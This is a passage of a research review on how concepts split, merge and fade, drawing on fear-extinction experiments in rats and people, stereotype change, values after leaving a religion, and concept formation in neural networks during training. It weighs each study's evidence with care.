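That group's fear had not fallen steadily. The day after extinction, the thinning and denser groups both froze more than the no-shock group. In *Corrigendum*, Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2021) removed one rat they had wrongly included in the 30-day experiment. In the new analysis, the thinning and denser groups also froze significantly more that day than at the end of extinction, while the no-shock group did not. The main result stayed the same.

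Gershman and colleagues suggest that extinction may have been less complete in the rats that received extra shocks, but argue that this does not undermine their conclusion because it should have made later recovery more likely. But an overnight rise in fear is itself a form of spontaneous recovery, and one would not expect it if the thinning schedule had already weakened the original fear. The next-day test also gave every rat four more tones without shocks, which may have reduced fear in the rats that were still afraid.

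The theory that inspired the experiment does not fully explain the results either. An animal that only tracked how often each cause brought shocks would have no reason to respond so differently to the two schedules. Gershman and colleagues conclude that a successful model must also represent how shock frequency changes over time.

### Weakening the shocks step by step

Kennedy, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain*, weakened the shocks instead of making them less frequent. Their rats learned to fear a tone paired with a 0.8-milliamp shock. Over three days of gradual extinction, the shock fell to 0.4, 0.2 and then 0.1 milliamps, while rats in standard extinction heard the tone alone. Both groups then heard the tone alone for at least one more day. The researchers ran six experiments, with about eight rats per group.

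| Experiment | What it added | Fear two or three weeks later | Fear after reminder shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic comparison | Lower after gradual extinction | Not tested |
| 2 | Reminder shocks | No clear difference | Lower after gradual extinction |
| 3 | The same weak shocks in scrambled order | No clear difference | Lower after gradual than after standard or scrambled |
| 4 | An immediate drop to 0.1 milliamps | Lower after gradual than in the other groups | No clear difference |
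| 5 | A change of box before extinction | Benefit reversed by the change | Not tested |
| 6 | A three-week delay before extinction | Benefit reversed by the delay | Benefit reversed by the delay |

Neither the scrambled shocks nor the immediate drop protected the rats, so exposure to weak shocks was not enough. The failure of the immediate drop also suggests that the gradual reduction did not work by making the rats remember the shock as mild. If it had, three days of the weakest shock should have worked at least as well.

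The benefit did not always appear in the same test, and with groups of only eight rats, chance could easily have affected the results. Pooling the experiments gives stronger evidence. The 46 rats that had gradual extinction under the basic conditions showed clearly less spontaneous recovery than the 47 that had standard extinction.

The last two experiments gave evidence against the model in Cochran and Cisler's *A flexible and generalizable model of online latent-state learning* (2019), which combines Rescorla and Wagner's learning rule with beliefs about which hidden state is active. In this model, only errors in predicting the shock can lead an animal to infer a new state, so gradual extinction should have worked even in a new box or after a delay. Instead, it left the rats more afraid than standard extinction did.

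Kennedy and colleagues suggest that the weaker shock and the change of surroundings together surprised the rats enough that they inferred a new state and learned about the weak shocks under that state. These rats would then have two concepts that predict shocks, whereas rats that had standard extinction have one that predicts shocks and one that predicts safety.

Gershman and colleagues describe a contrary result from 2002, when Kehoe and White conditioned a reflex of the rabbit's third eyelid, then gradually weakened the unpleasant stimulus that triggered it. The learned response shrank in proportion, but it recovered between sessions. Gershman and colleagues suggest that a steady fall in intensity may not feel steady, so the rabbits may still have experienced an abrupt change.

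The 2024 results show that lowering intensity can work in rats, at least when the intensity halves each day. The conflict between the studies may also be smaller than it looks, because gradual extinction may reduce the later return of fear without preventing recovery overnight. Kehoe and White saw recovery from one session to the next, and Gershman's thinning group showed it too. Kennedy's rats heard at least eight tones without any shock, then waited two or three weeks for the test.

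### Gradual extinction in people

Wang, Luck and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of gradual extinction training*, tested the three 2013 schedules on 108 people, 36 per schedule. Participants saw pictures of a fish and a bird, one of which came with an electric shock set to be unpleasant but not painful. The background colour changed for extinction, then changed back to test for renewal. The researchers measured skin conductance, which rises with sweating, and asked participants how strongly they expected a shock.

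The results were inconclusive. At the end of extinction, both groups that had received extra shocks still expected a shock more after one picture than after the other, and the thinning group's skin conductance still differed between the pictures. Because fear had not been extinguished in these groups, the researchers could not measure its return. Even in the no-shock group, renewal appeared in people's expectations but not in their skin conductance.

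Participants seem to have worked out the schedules. In the thinning group, the gap between shocks grew by one trial each time, so the next shock would have been due on trial 21. Expectations of a shock rose until then and fell when none came. In the denser group, the gaps had been shrinking, and expectations were high on trial 16, when the next shock would have been due. Wang and colleagues call this explanation speculative. If it is right, a schedule designed to stop people from forming a new concept led them to form the concept of shocks that come at changing but predictable intervals.

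Wang and colleagues report that earlier human studies had conflicting results. Shiban and colleagues (2015) found that people startled less after reminder shocks if they had gone through gradual extinction, but the groups already differed at the end of extinction. Quintero and colleagues (2021) found no benefit in three experiments with a total of 339 people. The evidence that gradual extinction prevents the return of fear therefore comes mainly from rats.

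### Fitting latent causes to individual mice

Huang and colleagues used the theory to estimate what individual mice had inferred. They compared ordinary mice with mice whose mutations cause amyloid-β, a protein that forms deposits in Alzheimer's disease, to build up. The 98 mice, aged 6 or 12 months, learned to fear a tone, went through extinction and then received a shock without the tone.

After the reminder shock, the ordinary mice froze about as much as they had after conditioning, whereas the Alzheimer's mice froze less. This was partly because the Alzheimer's mice had frozen more than the ordinary mice after conditioning. The two groups did not differ significantly after the reminder shock.

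In the fitted model, the Alzheimer's mice had a lower concentration parameter, so they were more likely to assign new experiences to old causes. At 12 months they also tolerated less variation among the events they assigned to a single cause, so they inferred extra causes around the time of the reminder shock. These extra causes began with little fear attached and reduced the influence of the older ones.

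The fit for the young ordinary mice is a problem for the usual account of extinction, because the model did not infer a new cause when the shocks stopped abruptly. It lowered the predictions attached to the old causes instead. The reminder shock then brought fear back by raising the prediction attached to the box, which added to the remaining fear of the tone. The return of fear therefore does not by itself show that an animal has formed a new concept.

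These estimates are uncertain. Huang and colleagues note that other parameter values might also fit the data, and they compared individual parameters in only 65 of the mice.

### Explanations that need no new cause

In *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones (2022) show that the older theory can also explain the return of fear if the animal learns about its surroundings. In their models, the animal adds up the predictions of everything present. Suppose that after conditioning the tone has a value of 1 and the box where extinction takes place has a value of 0. Each tone without a shock lowers both values by the same amount until they add up to zero, with the tone at 0.5 and the box at −0.5, and learning stops. The rat no longer freezes, but half of its fear of the tone remains, offset by the box, which has become a safety signal.

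If the rat hears the tone in a new box, fear returns at 0.5. Extinction in that box would lower the tone's value to 0.25, which fits the finding that extinction in several places reduces renewal. Shocks without the tone make the box a weaker safety signal, which explains reinstatement. To explain spontaneous recovery, Paskewitz and colleagues add the assumption that safety signals fade with time but danger signals do not. They cite an experiment by Hendersen in which a safety signal had lost some of its effect after 35 days, while a danger signal was as frightening as before.

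They explain gradual extinction by attention. Occasional shocks keep the animal attending to the tone, so more of the correction goes to the tone and less to the box. They set the model's parameters by hand to reproduce the direction of each result, so the match is only modest evidence. But the account also predicts that fear should increase less over time if the test takes place in a different box from extinction, because the safety signal is missing there from the start. They believed nobody had tested this prediction.

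On this account, an old value can survive without any new concept because the correction changes the value of something else in the situation. In *The erasure of reinstated fear*, Rescorla and Cunningham (1977) restored fear of an extinguished signal with shocks, then presented a different feared signal without shocks. Fear of the original signal fell sharply. This result is compatible with either theory. The animals might have inferred that the safe cause was active again, or the missing shocks might have lowered the value of the surroundings.

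In a third account, extinction creates a second memory, of the signal without the shock, which inhibits the first. This resembles the latent cause theory, but the two can lead to opposite advice for therapists. *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* describes a proposal by Craske and colleagues to strengthen the new memory by making the difference between what people fear will happen and what does happen as large as possible. Under the latent cause theory, a therapist who wants to change the old fear itself should keep surprises small enough that the person still attributes them to the old cause.

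The rat experiments support using small surprises, but they do not show that the old fear is gone. Kennedy and colleagues think that when shocks and harmless tones belong to the same state, the memory of the harmless tones interferes more effectively with the memory of the shocks. That interference might still fail later if the memory of the harmless tones is weaker. *Distinct representational properties of cues and contexts shape fear and reversal learning* found that, in a later test, people's representations from a phase without unpleasant outcomes returned less strongly than those from phases with them.

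Both of the 2013 schedules followed every shock with at least one tone without a shock, so rats on either schedule could have learned that one shock does not mean another will follow. That lesson would make reminder shocks less alarming, but it can't explain why only the thinning schedule prevented the return of fear.

### What fear can show about goals

Freezing is an evaluative response that probably reflects a prediction of a shock, but neither the response nor the prediction is a goal. The rats presumably disliked shocks throughout, and the experiments changed which signals they treated as warnings. These studies can show that a learned response survives a change of concepts, but not that a goal would.

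Different measures of fear also give different results. In *The impact of distal stress*, people's fear ratings, shock expectations and startle responses recovered after extinction, but their skin conductance did not. Recovery was no stronger after two weeks than after one day, although a time-based account predicts more recovery after a longer wait.

Expectations and desires can also change separately, so a researcher who measures only expectations can miss what happens to desire. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment by van den Akker and colleagues that paired a signal with chocolate mousse. Compared with people who had gone through standard extinction, those who had gone through gradual extinction were slower to expect mousse again when the pairings resumed, but their desire for it did not differ.

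Huang and colleagues gave many of their mice a second task that is closer to pursuing a goal. The mice learned which of 12 holes around a circular platform led to an escape box. The researchers then moved the box to the opposite side and later back. Ordinary mice more often checked both places, while Alzheimer's mice more often searched hole by hole around the edge. The return of a mouse's fear was almost uncorrelated with how its search for the second location had changed, both among the 32 older mice and among the 39 younger ones.

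Even in the maze, the mice's goal of escaping stayed the same, and only their beliefs about the route changed. An experimenter could test whether avoiding a signal has become a goal in its own right by asking people how likely a shock is and then offering them money to sit through the signal. If someone turned down the money despite being sure that no shock would come and not expecting to feel afraid, a prediction of harm could not explain the choice.

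## Studies of people who revise social categories or leave a religion

People, unlike rats, can report at least roughly which concepts they use and what they care about. Psychologists have asked people what they expect of a group after meeting members who don't fit its stereotype, how they treat outsiders once a larger group includes both, and what they value after leaving a religion. These situations resemble splitting, merging and dropping a concept, respectively.

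### Exceptions to a stereotype

Suppose someone who thinks lawyers are outgoing meets a shy one. They could revise the stereotype a little. They could also decide that this lawyer belongs to a distinct kind of lawyer (psychologists call this subgrouping), or that this person is an exception who doesn't really count (subtyping). Subgrouping splits the broad concept but keeps it. Subtyping is closer to creating a new concept, and it leaves the old one unchanged.

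*Structure learning principles of stereotype change* (Gershman and Cikara, 2022) treats all three reactions as results of the same inference. It defines a stereotype as a belief about how traits are distributed within a group. The observer infers from people's traits which of them belong to the same group. The prior over groupings is a Chinese restaurant process, or a nested one when groups can contain subgroups.

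The model predicts that moderate exceptions change a stereotype most. The more someone deviates, the further they would pull the group's average if the observer counted them as a member, but the less likely the observer is to count them. Suppose an observer already treats ten people as one group, and all ten score 1 for sociability on a scale where a member of an unfamiliar group would be expected to score 0. With the parameter values from most of Gershman and Cikara's simulations, an eleventh person would have these effects:

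| Newcomer's score | Probability of joining the group | Fall in the group's average if they join | Expected fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 79% | 0.023 | 0.018 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.045 | 0.027 |
| 0.25 | 26% | 0.068 | 0.018 |
| 0 | 5% | 0.091 | 0.004 |

When the model allows nested groups, it places a slightly unusual person in the existing group, creates a subgroup for a moderately unusual one, and treats a very unusual one as a subtype. The attempt to make shocks less frequent in the rat experiments relied on similar reasoning about small and large surprises.

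The model fits several older findings. In 1983 Weber and Crocker found that contrary evidence weakens a stereotype more when it is spread across many members of a group than when it is concentrated in a few. Kunda and Oleson later told people about an introverted lawyer. Those who also learned the size of the lawyer's firm changed their view of lawyers less, although firm size has nothing to do with introversion. Any distinguishing detail seems to make it easier to treat a person as an exception. In another study, Kunda and Oleson found that moderate exceptions changed a stereotype more than extreme ones.

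Gershman and Cikara reproduced the direction of these effects, but they did not fit the model to anyone's answers, and they chose by hand which groupings it would evaluate. Spicer and Sanborn (2017), in *A Rational Approach to Stereotype Change*, tested a similar model against data. They had 116 students read descriptions of 90 lawyers in which two thirds of the personality traits contradicted the stereotype. Half the students read descriptions in which 60 of the lawyers had all the contrary traits. The other students read descriptions in which the contrary traits were spread as evenly as possible among the lawyers. At intervals, the students estimated how many lawyers in 100 would have each trait.

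Students who saw the contrary traits spread out gave higher estimates for those traits, as the theory predicts, but their estimates for stereotypical traits did not clearly differ. The clustering model fitted the estimates best, but only by a very small margin, scoring 11,926 against 11,929 for a model that put every lawyer in a single group (lower is better). Its best-fitting version put each lawyer in a separate cluster, so it predicted no difference between the two sets of students.

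Putting exceptions in their own cluster may not protect a stereotype much. Suppose 20 of 30 lawyers are outgoing and 10 are shy, and the observer starts with a count of 1 for each trait. Spicer and Sanborn's formula gives the next lawyer a 65.6% chance of being outgoing if the observer pools all 30, and 66.4% if the observer puts the shy lawyers in their own cluster. The figures are close because the observer still counts the shy cluster when predicting what a lawyer will be like. The stereotype stays intact only if the observer leaves the exceptions out when thinking about the group.

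### Seven experiments on political opinions

Martinez, Krasner and colleagues, in *Social Group Discovery, Structure, and Stereotype Updating* (2025), tested Gershman and Cikara's predictions in seven online experiments with a total of 2,268 participants. Participants saw photographs of six or eight people, guessed whether each person agreed with a series of political statements, and learned the right answer after each guess. In the first five experiments, most of the people in the photographs nearly always agreed with one another, but one, the deviant, disagreed with the majority on a set share of the issues, from none to all.

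Participants then rated how similar each pair of people was. From these ratings, a statistical model estimated how many groups each participant perceived. Averages from five of the experiments were:

| Experiment | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight people, one deviant | 1.61 | 1.66 | 1.87 | 2.12 | 2.40 |
| Six people, one deviant | 1.68 | 1.65 | 2.11 | 2.27 | 2.40 |
| Six Democrats or Republicans, one deviant | 1.63 | 1.85 | 2.14 | 2.16 | 2.41 |
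| Participant included, disagreement scattered | 1.38 | 1.37 | 1.56 | 1.99 | 2.20 |
| Participant included, same people always disagree | 1.59 | 2.58 | 2.52 | 2.69 | 2.58 |

In the last two rows, the percentage is the share of people who disagreed with the participant, who now counted as part of the group.

Martinez and colleagues conclude that participants subgrouped the deviant as disagreement rose to 25% and subtyped the deviant from 50%. Those thresholds describe the first five experiments. In two other experiments, where the participant was in the group, a second group first appeared at 75% disagreement in one and at 25% in the other.

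The evidence is stronger for subtyping than for subgrouping. At 25%, participants rated the deviant as less similar to the others, but the average number of groups stayed below two. This would be expected if participants saw a branch within a single group, but it would also happen if some saw one group and others saw two.

The researchers also tested whether setting the deviant apart restored the stereotype of everyone else. Participants guessed a new person's opinion and rated their confidence in the guess. Confidence should have fallen as the deviant disagreed more, then risen again once participants no longer counted the deviant as a member. Confidence followed this pattern only in the two experiments that included the participant.

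Even those two results are weak evidence for the theory. The percentage in these experiments was the share of other people who disagreed with the participant. A newcomer's opinion was easy to guess at 0% and 100%, when the others all held the same opinion, but at 50%, when they were evenly divided, a guess was little better than chance. Confidence would therefore have dipped near 50% even if participants had only counted opinions and never formed groups. In the first experiment, different people also disagreed on each issue, so participants couldn't learn who the deviants were.

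In an exploratory analysis, Martinez and colleagues looked at how similar participants thought the other members were to one another. In the first five experiments, how much those members actually agreed did not depend on the deviant. Yet perceived similarity tended to fall as the deviant disagreed more, and in most of the experiments it rose again as the disagreement grew further. This fits the theory, but the rise was not always statistically significant, and the researchers chose the measure after the confidence ratings had mostly failed to show the effect.

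All of these measures concern what people believe about a group's opinions, not how much they like the group. The closest to an evaluation was a question about how strongly participants identified with their own political party. Their ratings fell after the task by about 3 points out of 100 in one experiment and 2 in the other, and the drop did not clearly depend on how many people had disagreed with them. A person could also revise a belief about what a group thinks and still dislike its members, just as a rat can change its expectations and still freeze.

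### Treating two groups as one

The psychologists Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio developed the common ingroup identity model, which proposes that people who start to see two groups as one will come to like and favour the former outsiders as they do their own group.

Gaertner and Dovidio's prediction differs from the way the berry agent merges two values. If someone rates insiders at 8 and outsiders at 2, and the groups are the same size, pooling the ratings as the berry agent does would give everyone a 5. Gaertner and Dovidio expect the outsiders' rating to rise towards 8, because the high rating belongs to the concept "us", which now includes them.

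In a 1989 experiment, Gaertner, Mann, Murrell and Dovidio brought together members of two small groups and led them to think of everyone present as one group, as two groups or as separate individuals. Merging the two groups into one reduced bias mainly by making former outsiders more attractive. Dropping the group concepts and thinking of everyone as individuals also reduced bias, but mainly by making former insiders less attractive.

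In a 2005 field experiment by Levine and colleagues, Manchester United supporters answered questions about their team and then saw a stranger fall and cry out in pain. When the stranger wore the shirt of a rival club, Liverpool, 3 of 10 supporters helped. Among other supporters, who had answered questions about being a football fan in general, 7 of 10 helped a stranger in a Liverpool shirt, but only 2 of 9 helped one in a plain shirt. The samples were small, but the results suggest that broadening a group identity benefits the people it newly includes and does little for anyone still outside it.

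Merging can also increase bias. Crisp, Stone and Hall (2006) found this in experiments that described two groups as one, but only among people who identified strongly with their original group. Keeping the original groups visible inside the larger one prevented the increase. Stone (2007), in *Superordinate and subgroup identification*, adds that people's attachment to the larger group should matter, and that few researchers had studied it. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *共同内群体认同的心理效应及其影响因素*, a Chinese-language review of the model, still call for repeated tests of its contradictory results.

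Other studies test whether people stop relying on a category when a better one becomes available. People who have to remember who sided with whom in an argument often use race as a cue, but they do so less once they have more accurate information about the sides. The effect was small across nine estimates from five American studies, with an average correlation of about 0.14 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.19). It also concerns memory, and someone who no longer uses race to remember a person's allies may still have the same feelings about race.

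### What people keep after leaving a religion

Someone who loses their faith may stop using concepts, such as God's will, that once justified many of their values. To find out whether people lose those values too, researchers usually compare currently religious, formerly religious and never religious people. They call whatever former believers still share with believers "religious residue".

Daryl Van Tongeren and colleagues introduced the idea in *Religious Residue* (2021). Their first study surveyed 3,071 adults in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong, about a fifth of whom had left a religion. Current believers rated themselves highest on helpfulness and on concern that everyone in a group should do well. Former believers came next, and people who had never been religious rated themselves lowest.

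The second study, of 1,626 people in the same places, also measured behaviour. Participants could give part of their payment to the charity Save the Children, and could volunteer to spend up to 15 minutes on another survey. Former believers donated more than people who had never been religious and less than current believers. Among those who volunteered, current believers offered more time than the other two groups.

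Young (2020) points out in *People who have lost their religion show "residues" of religious past* that participants in both studies first answered questions about their religious identity. This may have reminded current and former believers of religious teaching about generosity.

The third study used annual surveys of New Zealand voters from 2009 to 2017. Volunteers who left their religion in a given year were much more likely to keep volunteering than to stop. Young notes that volunteering can be part of anyone's identity and hard to change for that reason. To attribute its persistence to religion, one would need to know how often people keep volunteering when some other part of their life changes.

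Later studies used questionnaires to measure morals and values more directly. *Religious Identity and Morality* (2021) measured support for five "moral foundations": care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Its three samples were 312 people, 957 people, and 2,071 young Americans whom researchers had surveyed four times. A related study followed young Americans from adolescence into their twenties and asked about the ten basic values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme. *Religiosity Decline in Europe* describes such values as beliefs about, or mental representations of, motivations and goals. These questionnaires therefore come closer to measuring goals than the fear experiments do, although people don't always act on the values they endorse.

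Some of the researchers summarise the results in The Conversation's *Faith still shapes morals and values even after people are done*, as does Gayman (2021) in *'Residue effect'*. *Study finds a shift toward liberal politics after leaving religion* (Petrova, 2025) describes a later paper on politics.

| What researchers measured | Where former believers stood |
|---|---|
| Care, loyalty, authority, purity | Between current believers and people never religious |
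| Fairness | About level with current believers |
| Security, conformity, tradition | Between the two groups |
| Benevolence | Not clearly different from people never religious |
| Self-direction, hedonism, achievement | Higher than people never religious |
| Political orientation | About as liberal as people never religious, or slightly more so |

According to the article in The Conversation, former believers' morals and values are closer to those of religious Americans than to those of Americans who were never religious. This resemblance was strongest among former evangelical Protestants, and smaller and less consistent among people who had left other traditions. It also seemed to fade over time after they left.

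The researchers speculate that former believers score higher on self-direction, hedonism and achievement because they enjoy freedoms their religion had restricted. These higher scores are not residue in the usual sense. If the researchers are right, people who drop a concept may come to value what was forbidden under it.

Politics is the clearest exception. The paper that Petrova describes, also by Van Tongeren and colleagues, combined six surveys of 7,089 adults with two studies that followed young people over time. In those two studies, former believers' politics matched those of people who had never been religious, no matter how long ago they had left religion. The researchers measured politics with a single broad question, so views on particular issues might have persisted undetected.

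### Values that may have come before the exit

These comparisons could be misleading if people who leave a religion already differed from other believers before they left. Suppose believers rate tradition at 5 on average and people who were never religious rate it at 3. If those who will later leave already rate it at 4, and leaving changes nothing, a survey will find them halfway between the other groups. It will look as though leaving halved the gap between them and people who were never religious.

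In *Psychological changes during faith exit* (2018), Hui, Cheung and colleagues surveyed 632 Chinese Protestants before any of them had left the faith. Within three years, 188 had left. The beliefs and values of those who left had looked more like those of non-believers from the start. According to Jarrett's summary of the study, they already tended to value conformity, tradition and benevolence less, and self-direction, hedonism and power more.

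After they left, their values changed in much the same way as those of people who stayed, except that stimulation became more important to them. Hui and colleagues think that beliefs and values may have begun to change long before the exit, in which case the survey started too late to measure those changes. The result may therefore not mean that most values survive the loss of a faith.

Other studies suggest that leaving a religion is the end of a long process. *Characteristics, Predictors and Outcomes of Religious Deconversion* drew on 4,451 people in Germany and the United States, 502 of whom researchers followed over time. Those who left had been less religious beforehand on every measure. *Psychological predictors of Chinese Christians’ church attendance and religious steadfastness* (2015) found that some values and personality traits came before changes in attendance and commitment.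 *Leaving the Catholic Church* cites evidence that dissatisfaction can precede a formal exit and religion can become less central to a person's life before they leave. The date when someone stops calling themselves religious is therefore weak evidence of when their concepts changed.

Political change may instead follow religious change. In a sample of 1,857 adolescents and young adults, changes in religious identity tended to come before changes in political orientation, and politics did not significantly predict later changes in religion. This is better evidence that leaving a religion affects other attitudes, though something else could have caused both changes. For example, Pew Research Center (2025) links switching religion in the United States to age and political party, among other factors. Bleidorn, Lenhausen and colleagues (2024), in *Psychological change before and after religious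 conversion and deconversion*, call the earlier research on such changes inconclusive.

Former believers also tend to keep religious friends and relatives. PsyPost's *New study identifies another key difference between religious nones and religious dones* reports that former believers were more likely than people who had never been religious to hide their lack of religion in religious settings. The researchers attribute this to continuing contact with believers. Religious friends and relatives could also keep old values in place by rewarding former believers for acting on them, and those values might disappear if the person moved away. Either this loss of contact or a slowly weakening habit would fit the finding that the residue fades.

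Some evidence also weighs against a lasting influence from upbringing. In *Religious Pro-Sociality*, 766 Spaniards played games in which they could share money with a stranger or trust one. Non-religious players shared less than religious ones, but two subgroups of non-religious players did not differ. The paper interprets this as evidence against the idea that parents pass on their values, and suggests that recent events in a person's life may matter more than early education.

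Most of this research defines leaving a religion by how people identify themselves, which is only a rough sign that they have abandoned a concept. People may leave a church and still believe in God, or keep attending after they stop believing. Even convinced atheists have the concept of God and can say what God would forbid. To show that people kept a value after abandoning the concept it was tied to, researchers would have to ask former believers how they now justify the value and whether they still use concepts such as sin to judge what someone has done.

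Cause and effect are also hard to separate for people who join a religion. In the study of Schwartz's values, young people who had grown up without a religion and then joined one valued security even more than those who had always been religious. Philip Schwadel, the sociologist who led the study, could not tell whether they had learned to value security from their new religion or had joined because they already valued it.

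## Concepts forming and fading in neural networks during training

Psychologists can rarely tell when the concepts of a person who left a religion began to change. Changes in a neural network are easier to follow because researchers can save copies of it during training, called checkpoints, and compare them afterwards. But a network's concepts are not labelled, so researchers study networks small enough to analyse completely, or train a second program to look for concepts in a larger one.

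### Two results from small networks

In 2019, Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli explained why some networks learn broad distinctions before narrow ones, a pattern called progressive differentiation. They analysed deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but lack the non-linear steps of an ordinary network. Each network receives an item and learns to predict its properties.

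A standard technique, singular value decomposition, breaks the associations between items and properties into separate patterns. Each pattern pairs a grouping of the items, such as animals versus plants, with the properties that go with it. Its singular value, s, measures how much of the data it accounts for. If the network's weights start out small, the strength of each pattern in the network grows over time as

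a(t) = s × e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

where a₀ is the starting strength and τ sets the speed of learning. The strength stays near zero for a while, rises quickly and levels off at s. Patterns with larger singular values rise sooner.

Suppose a network learns about glossy berries, matte berries and two kinds of nut, all equally common. All four are edible, berries are juicy, nuts have shells, and each kind also has one property of its own. The singular value is 1.73 for the distinction between berries and nuts, and 1 for the distinctions between the two kinds of berry and between the two kinds of nut. If each distinction starts at a strength of 0.001, the one between berries and nuts reaches half its final strength after about 2.2 units of time, and the other two after about 3.5.

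If the network also predicts reward as a minor part of its task, its values will change in the same way. Glossy berries are worth 12 and matte ones 4, so for a time the network will predict about 8 for both, and then the two values will move apart as it learns the distinction. Each new concept therefore starts with its parent's value, although nobody gave the network a rule for this. If reward were a larger part of the task, the network would learn to tell the berries apart sooner.

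Networks can also drop a solution they have learned. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. The network was trained on 30% of the possible pairs and soon memorised their answers, but it did badly on the rest. It became accurate on those only after roughly 10,000 rounds of training. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

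Nanda and colleagues found that the network ended up using a general method that represents each number by sines and cosines at a few frequencies and combines them with trigonometric identities. They measured this method and the memorised answers separately by removing either those frequencies or everything else. The general method grew for thousands of rounds while accuracy on new pairs hardly changed. Accuracy jumped when the network lost the memorised answers. The training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favoured the general method because that method needed less total weight to fit the same pairs.

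Both results come from tasks whose structure the researchers knew in advance. Later work has tried to track concepts in language models, where nobody can list beforehand what the network will learn.

### How researchers extract a feature and follow it

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it represents a token as a long list of numbers, its activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to describe these activations as a sum of a few features taken from a large dictionary. For activations h, it computes

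z = σ(E h + b)

ĥ = D z + b′

The encoder E and the function σ determine how active each feature is, and most features have an activation of zero. Each column of the decoder D is one feature's direction. Training makes the reconstruction ĥ close to h while penalising the use of many features at once. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most and describe what those texts have in common.

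Autoencoders trained separately on two checkpoints list their features in different orders and learn partly different ones, so someone would have to match them up afterwards. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for all the checkpoints:

f = σ(Σ E_c h_c + b)

ĥ_c = D_c f + b_c

Here c is a checkpoint, and the sum is over all checkpoints. Each feature has a single activation for each token but a separate direction at every checkpoint. The penalty depends on the lengths of these directions, so a feature's direction shrinks to almost zero at checkpoints that don't use it. When a feature forms during training, its direction starts short and grows.

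Because a crosscoder shares the activations, it cannot easily show a widening concept as a single feature. If a network's concept "red berry" gradually widens to cover all berries, the crosscoder will tend to show a narrow feature fading and a broad one forming, even if the network never replaced one concept with another.

### From pieces of words to grammatical classes

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) followed the features that help a language model make verbs agree with their subjects. One of their models, the open billion-parameter Pythia-1B, improved its accuracy on agreement from about 50% (chance) after 128 million tokens of training to above 90% after 4 billion. They trained a crosscoder with 16,384 features on the middle layer of the checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens.

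To find out which features mattered, Bayazit and colleagues looked at how a model's predictions change when a feature is set to zero. Suppose a model gives the right verb a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.2, and without the feature it gives both 0.4. The log of the ratio of wrong to right rises from −1.1 to 0, so the feature's effect is 1.1. They estimated these effects from gradients, which is faster than removing thousands of features one at a time. They then divided the size of each feature's effect at one checkpoint by the sum of its effect sizes at all three.

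| What the feature detects | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 53% | 33% | 15% |
| The word piece "man" | 52% | 1% | 46% |
| Plural nouns for people | 2% | 68% | 30% |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0% | 18% | 82% |
| Prepositions | 0% | 1% | 99% |

Early in training, the model relied heavily on features that detected particular word pieces and irregular words. By 4 billion tokens, it was using features for whole groups of words, and by the end of training it had acquired more specialised grammatical features. Many of the early features lost their influence, although the one for "man" later regained it.

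These percentages compare the sizes of effects, not their direction, so a feature that helped at one checkpoint and hurt at another would appear to have kept its role. They also measure only how much a feature contributes to one task, so a feature whose share falls to 1% may still be present and doing something else.

The model's accuracy on agreement barely changed between 4 and 286 billion tokens, but the features behind it kept changing. The accuracy of OLMo-1B, another open model, also mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, while its activations were still shifting at 3 trillion. An agent could therefore make the same choices at two points in its training while relying on different concepts. Someone watching only its choices would see no sign of the change until the agent met cases where the two sets of concepts lead to different choices.

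Bayazit and colleagues also report that features merged across languages in BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model. Early in training, many features served a single language, such as a feature that detected the main verb in English. Later features more often served several languages. For each pair of languages, the researchers counted how many of the ten most important features for agreement the two shared. The overlap dipped slightly for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese between 6 and 55 billion tokens, then rose well above its starting level by 341 billion. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the others, and many of those Hindi did share detected punctuation and brackets.

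A merge would produce greater overlap, but so would the network dropping its single-language features and separately learning shared ones. One of the shared features, a detector for relative pronouns such as "who" and "que", was about equally important at all three checkpoints, so it had not recently formed from narrower ones. The two processes would affect values differently, because a merged feature would start with whatever effects its predecessors had on the network's output, whereas a new feature might have to acquire its own.

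### A turning point early in training

Three checkpoints give only a rough idea of when features form. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) used 32 checkpoints each from Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, covering all 143,000 steps of training. They measured a feature's presence by the length of its direction. To check this measure, they trained simple classifiers on a single checkpoint's activations to detect when each feature was active. The classifiers tended to make fewer errors when the direction was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87 between length and error.

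Most features followed one of two patterns. Some existed in the random network before training began, dropped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly decayed. Others began to form around step 1,000. Pythia processes about two million tokens per step, so step 1,000 comes at about two billion tokens. That is between the first two checkpoints that Bayazit and colleagues compared, which may be why those checkpoints relied on such different features.

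Before the turning point, the model mainly learned how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which. Its predictions soon matched those frequencies closely, and most features appeared only after that. Simple features usually came first. Features that respond to the preceding token formed between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, while features that recognise a repeated sequence and help the model continue it mostly formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 features and found that the more complex ones tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31.

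The language models learned particular word pieces before broad classes, the reverse of the progressive differentiation seen in the linear networks. Both orders may follow from the tendency of a network trained by gradients to learn first whatever reduces its errors fastest. In Saxe's data that was the broad groupings, whereas in ordinary text a few very common tokens account for a large share of what a model has to predict. If so, a network's values won't necessarily attach to broad concepts first and narrow later, because the order will depend on which predictions reduce its errors fastest on the training data.

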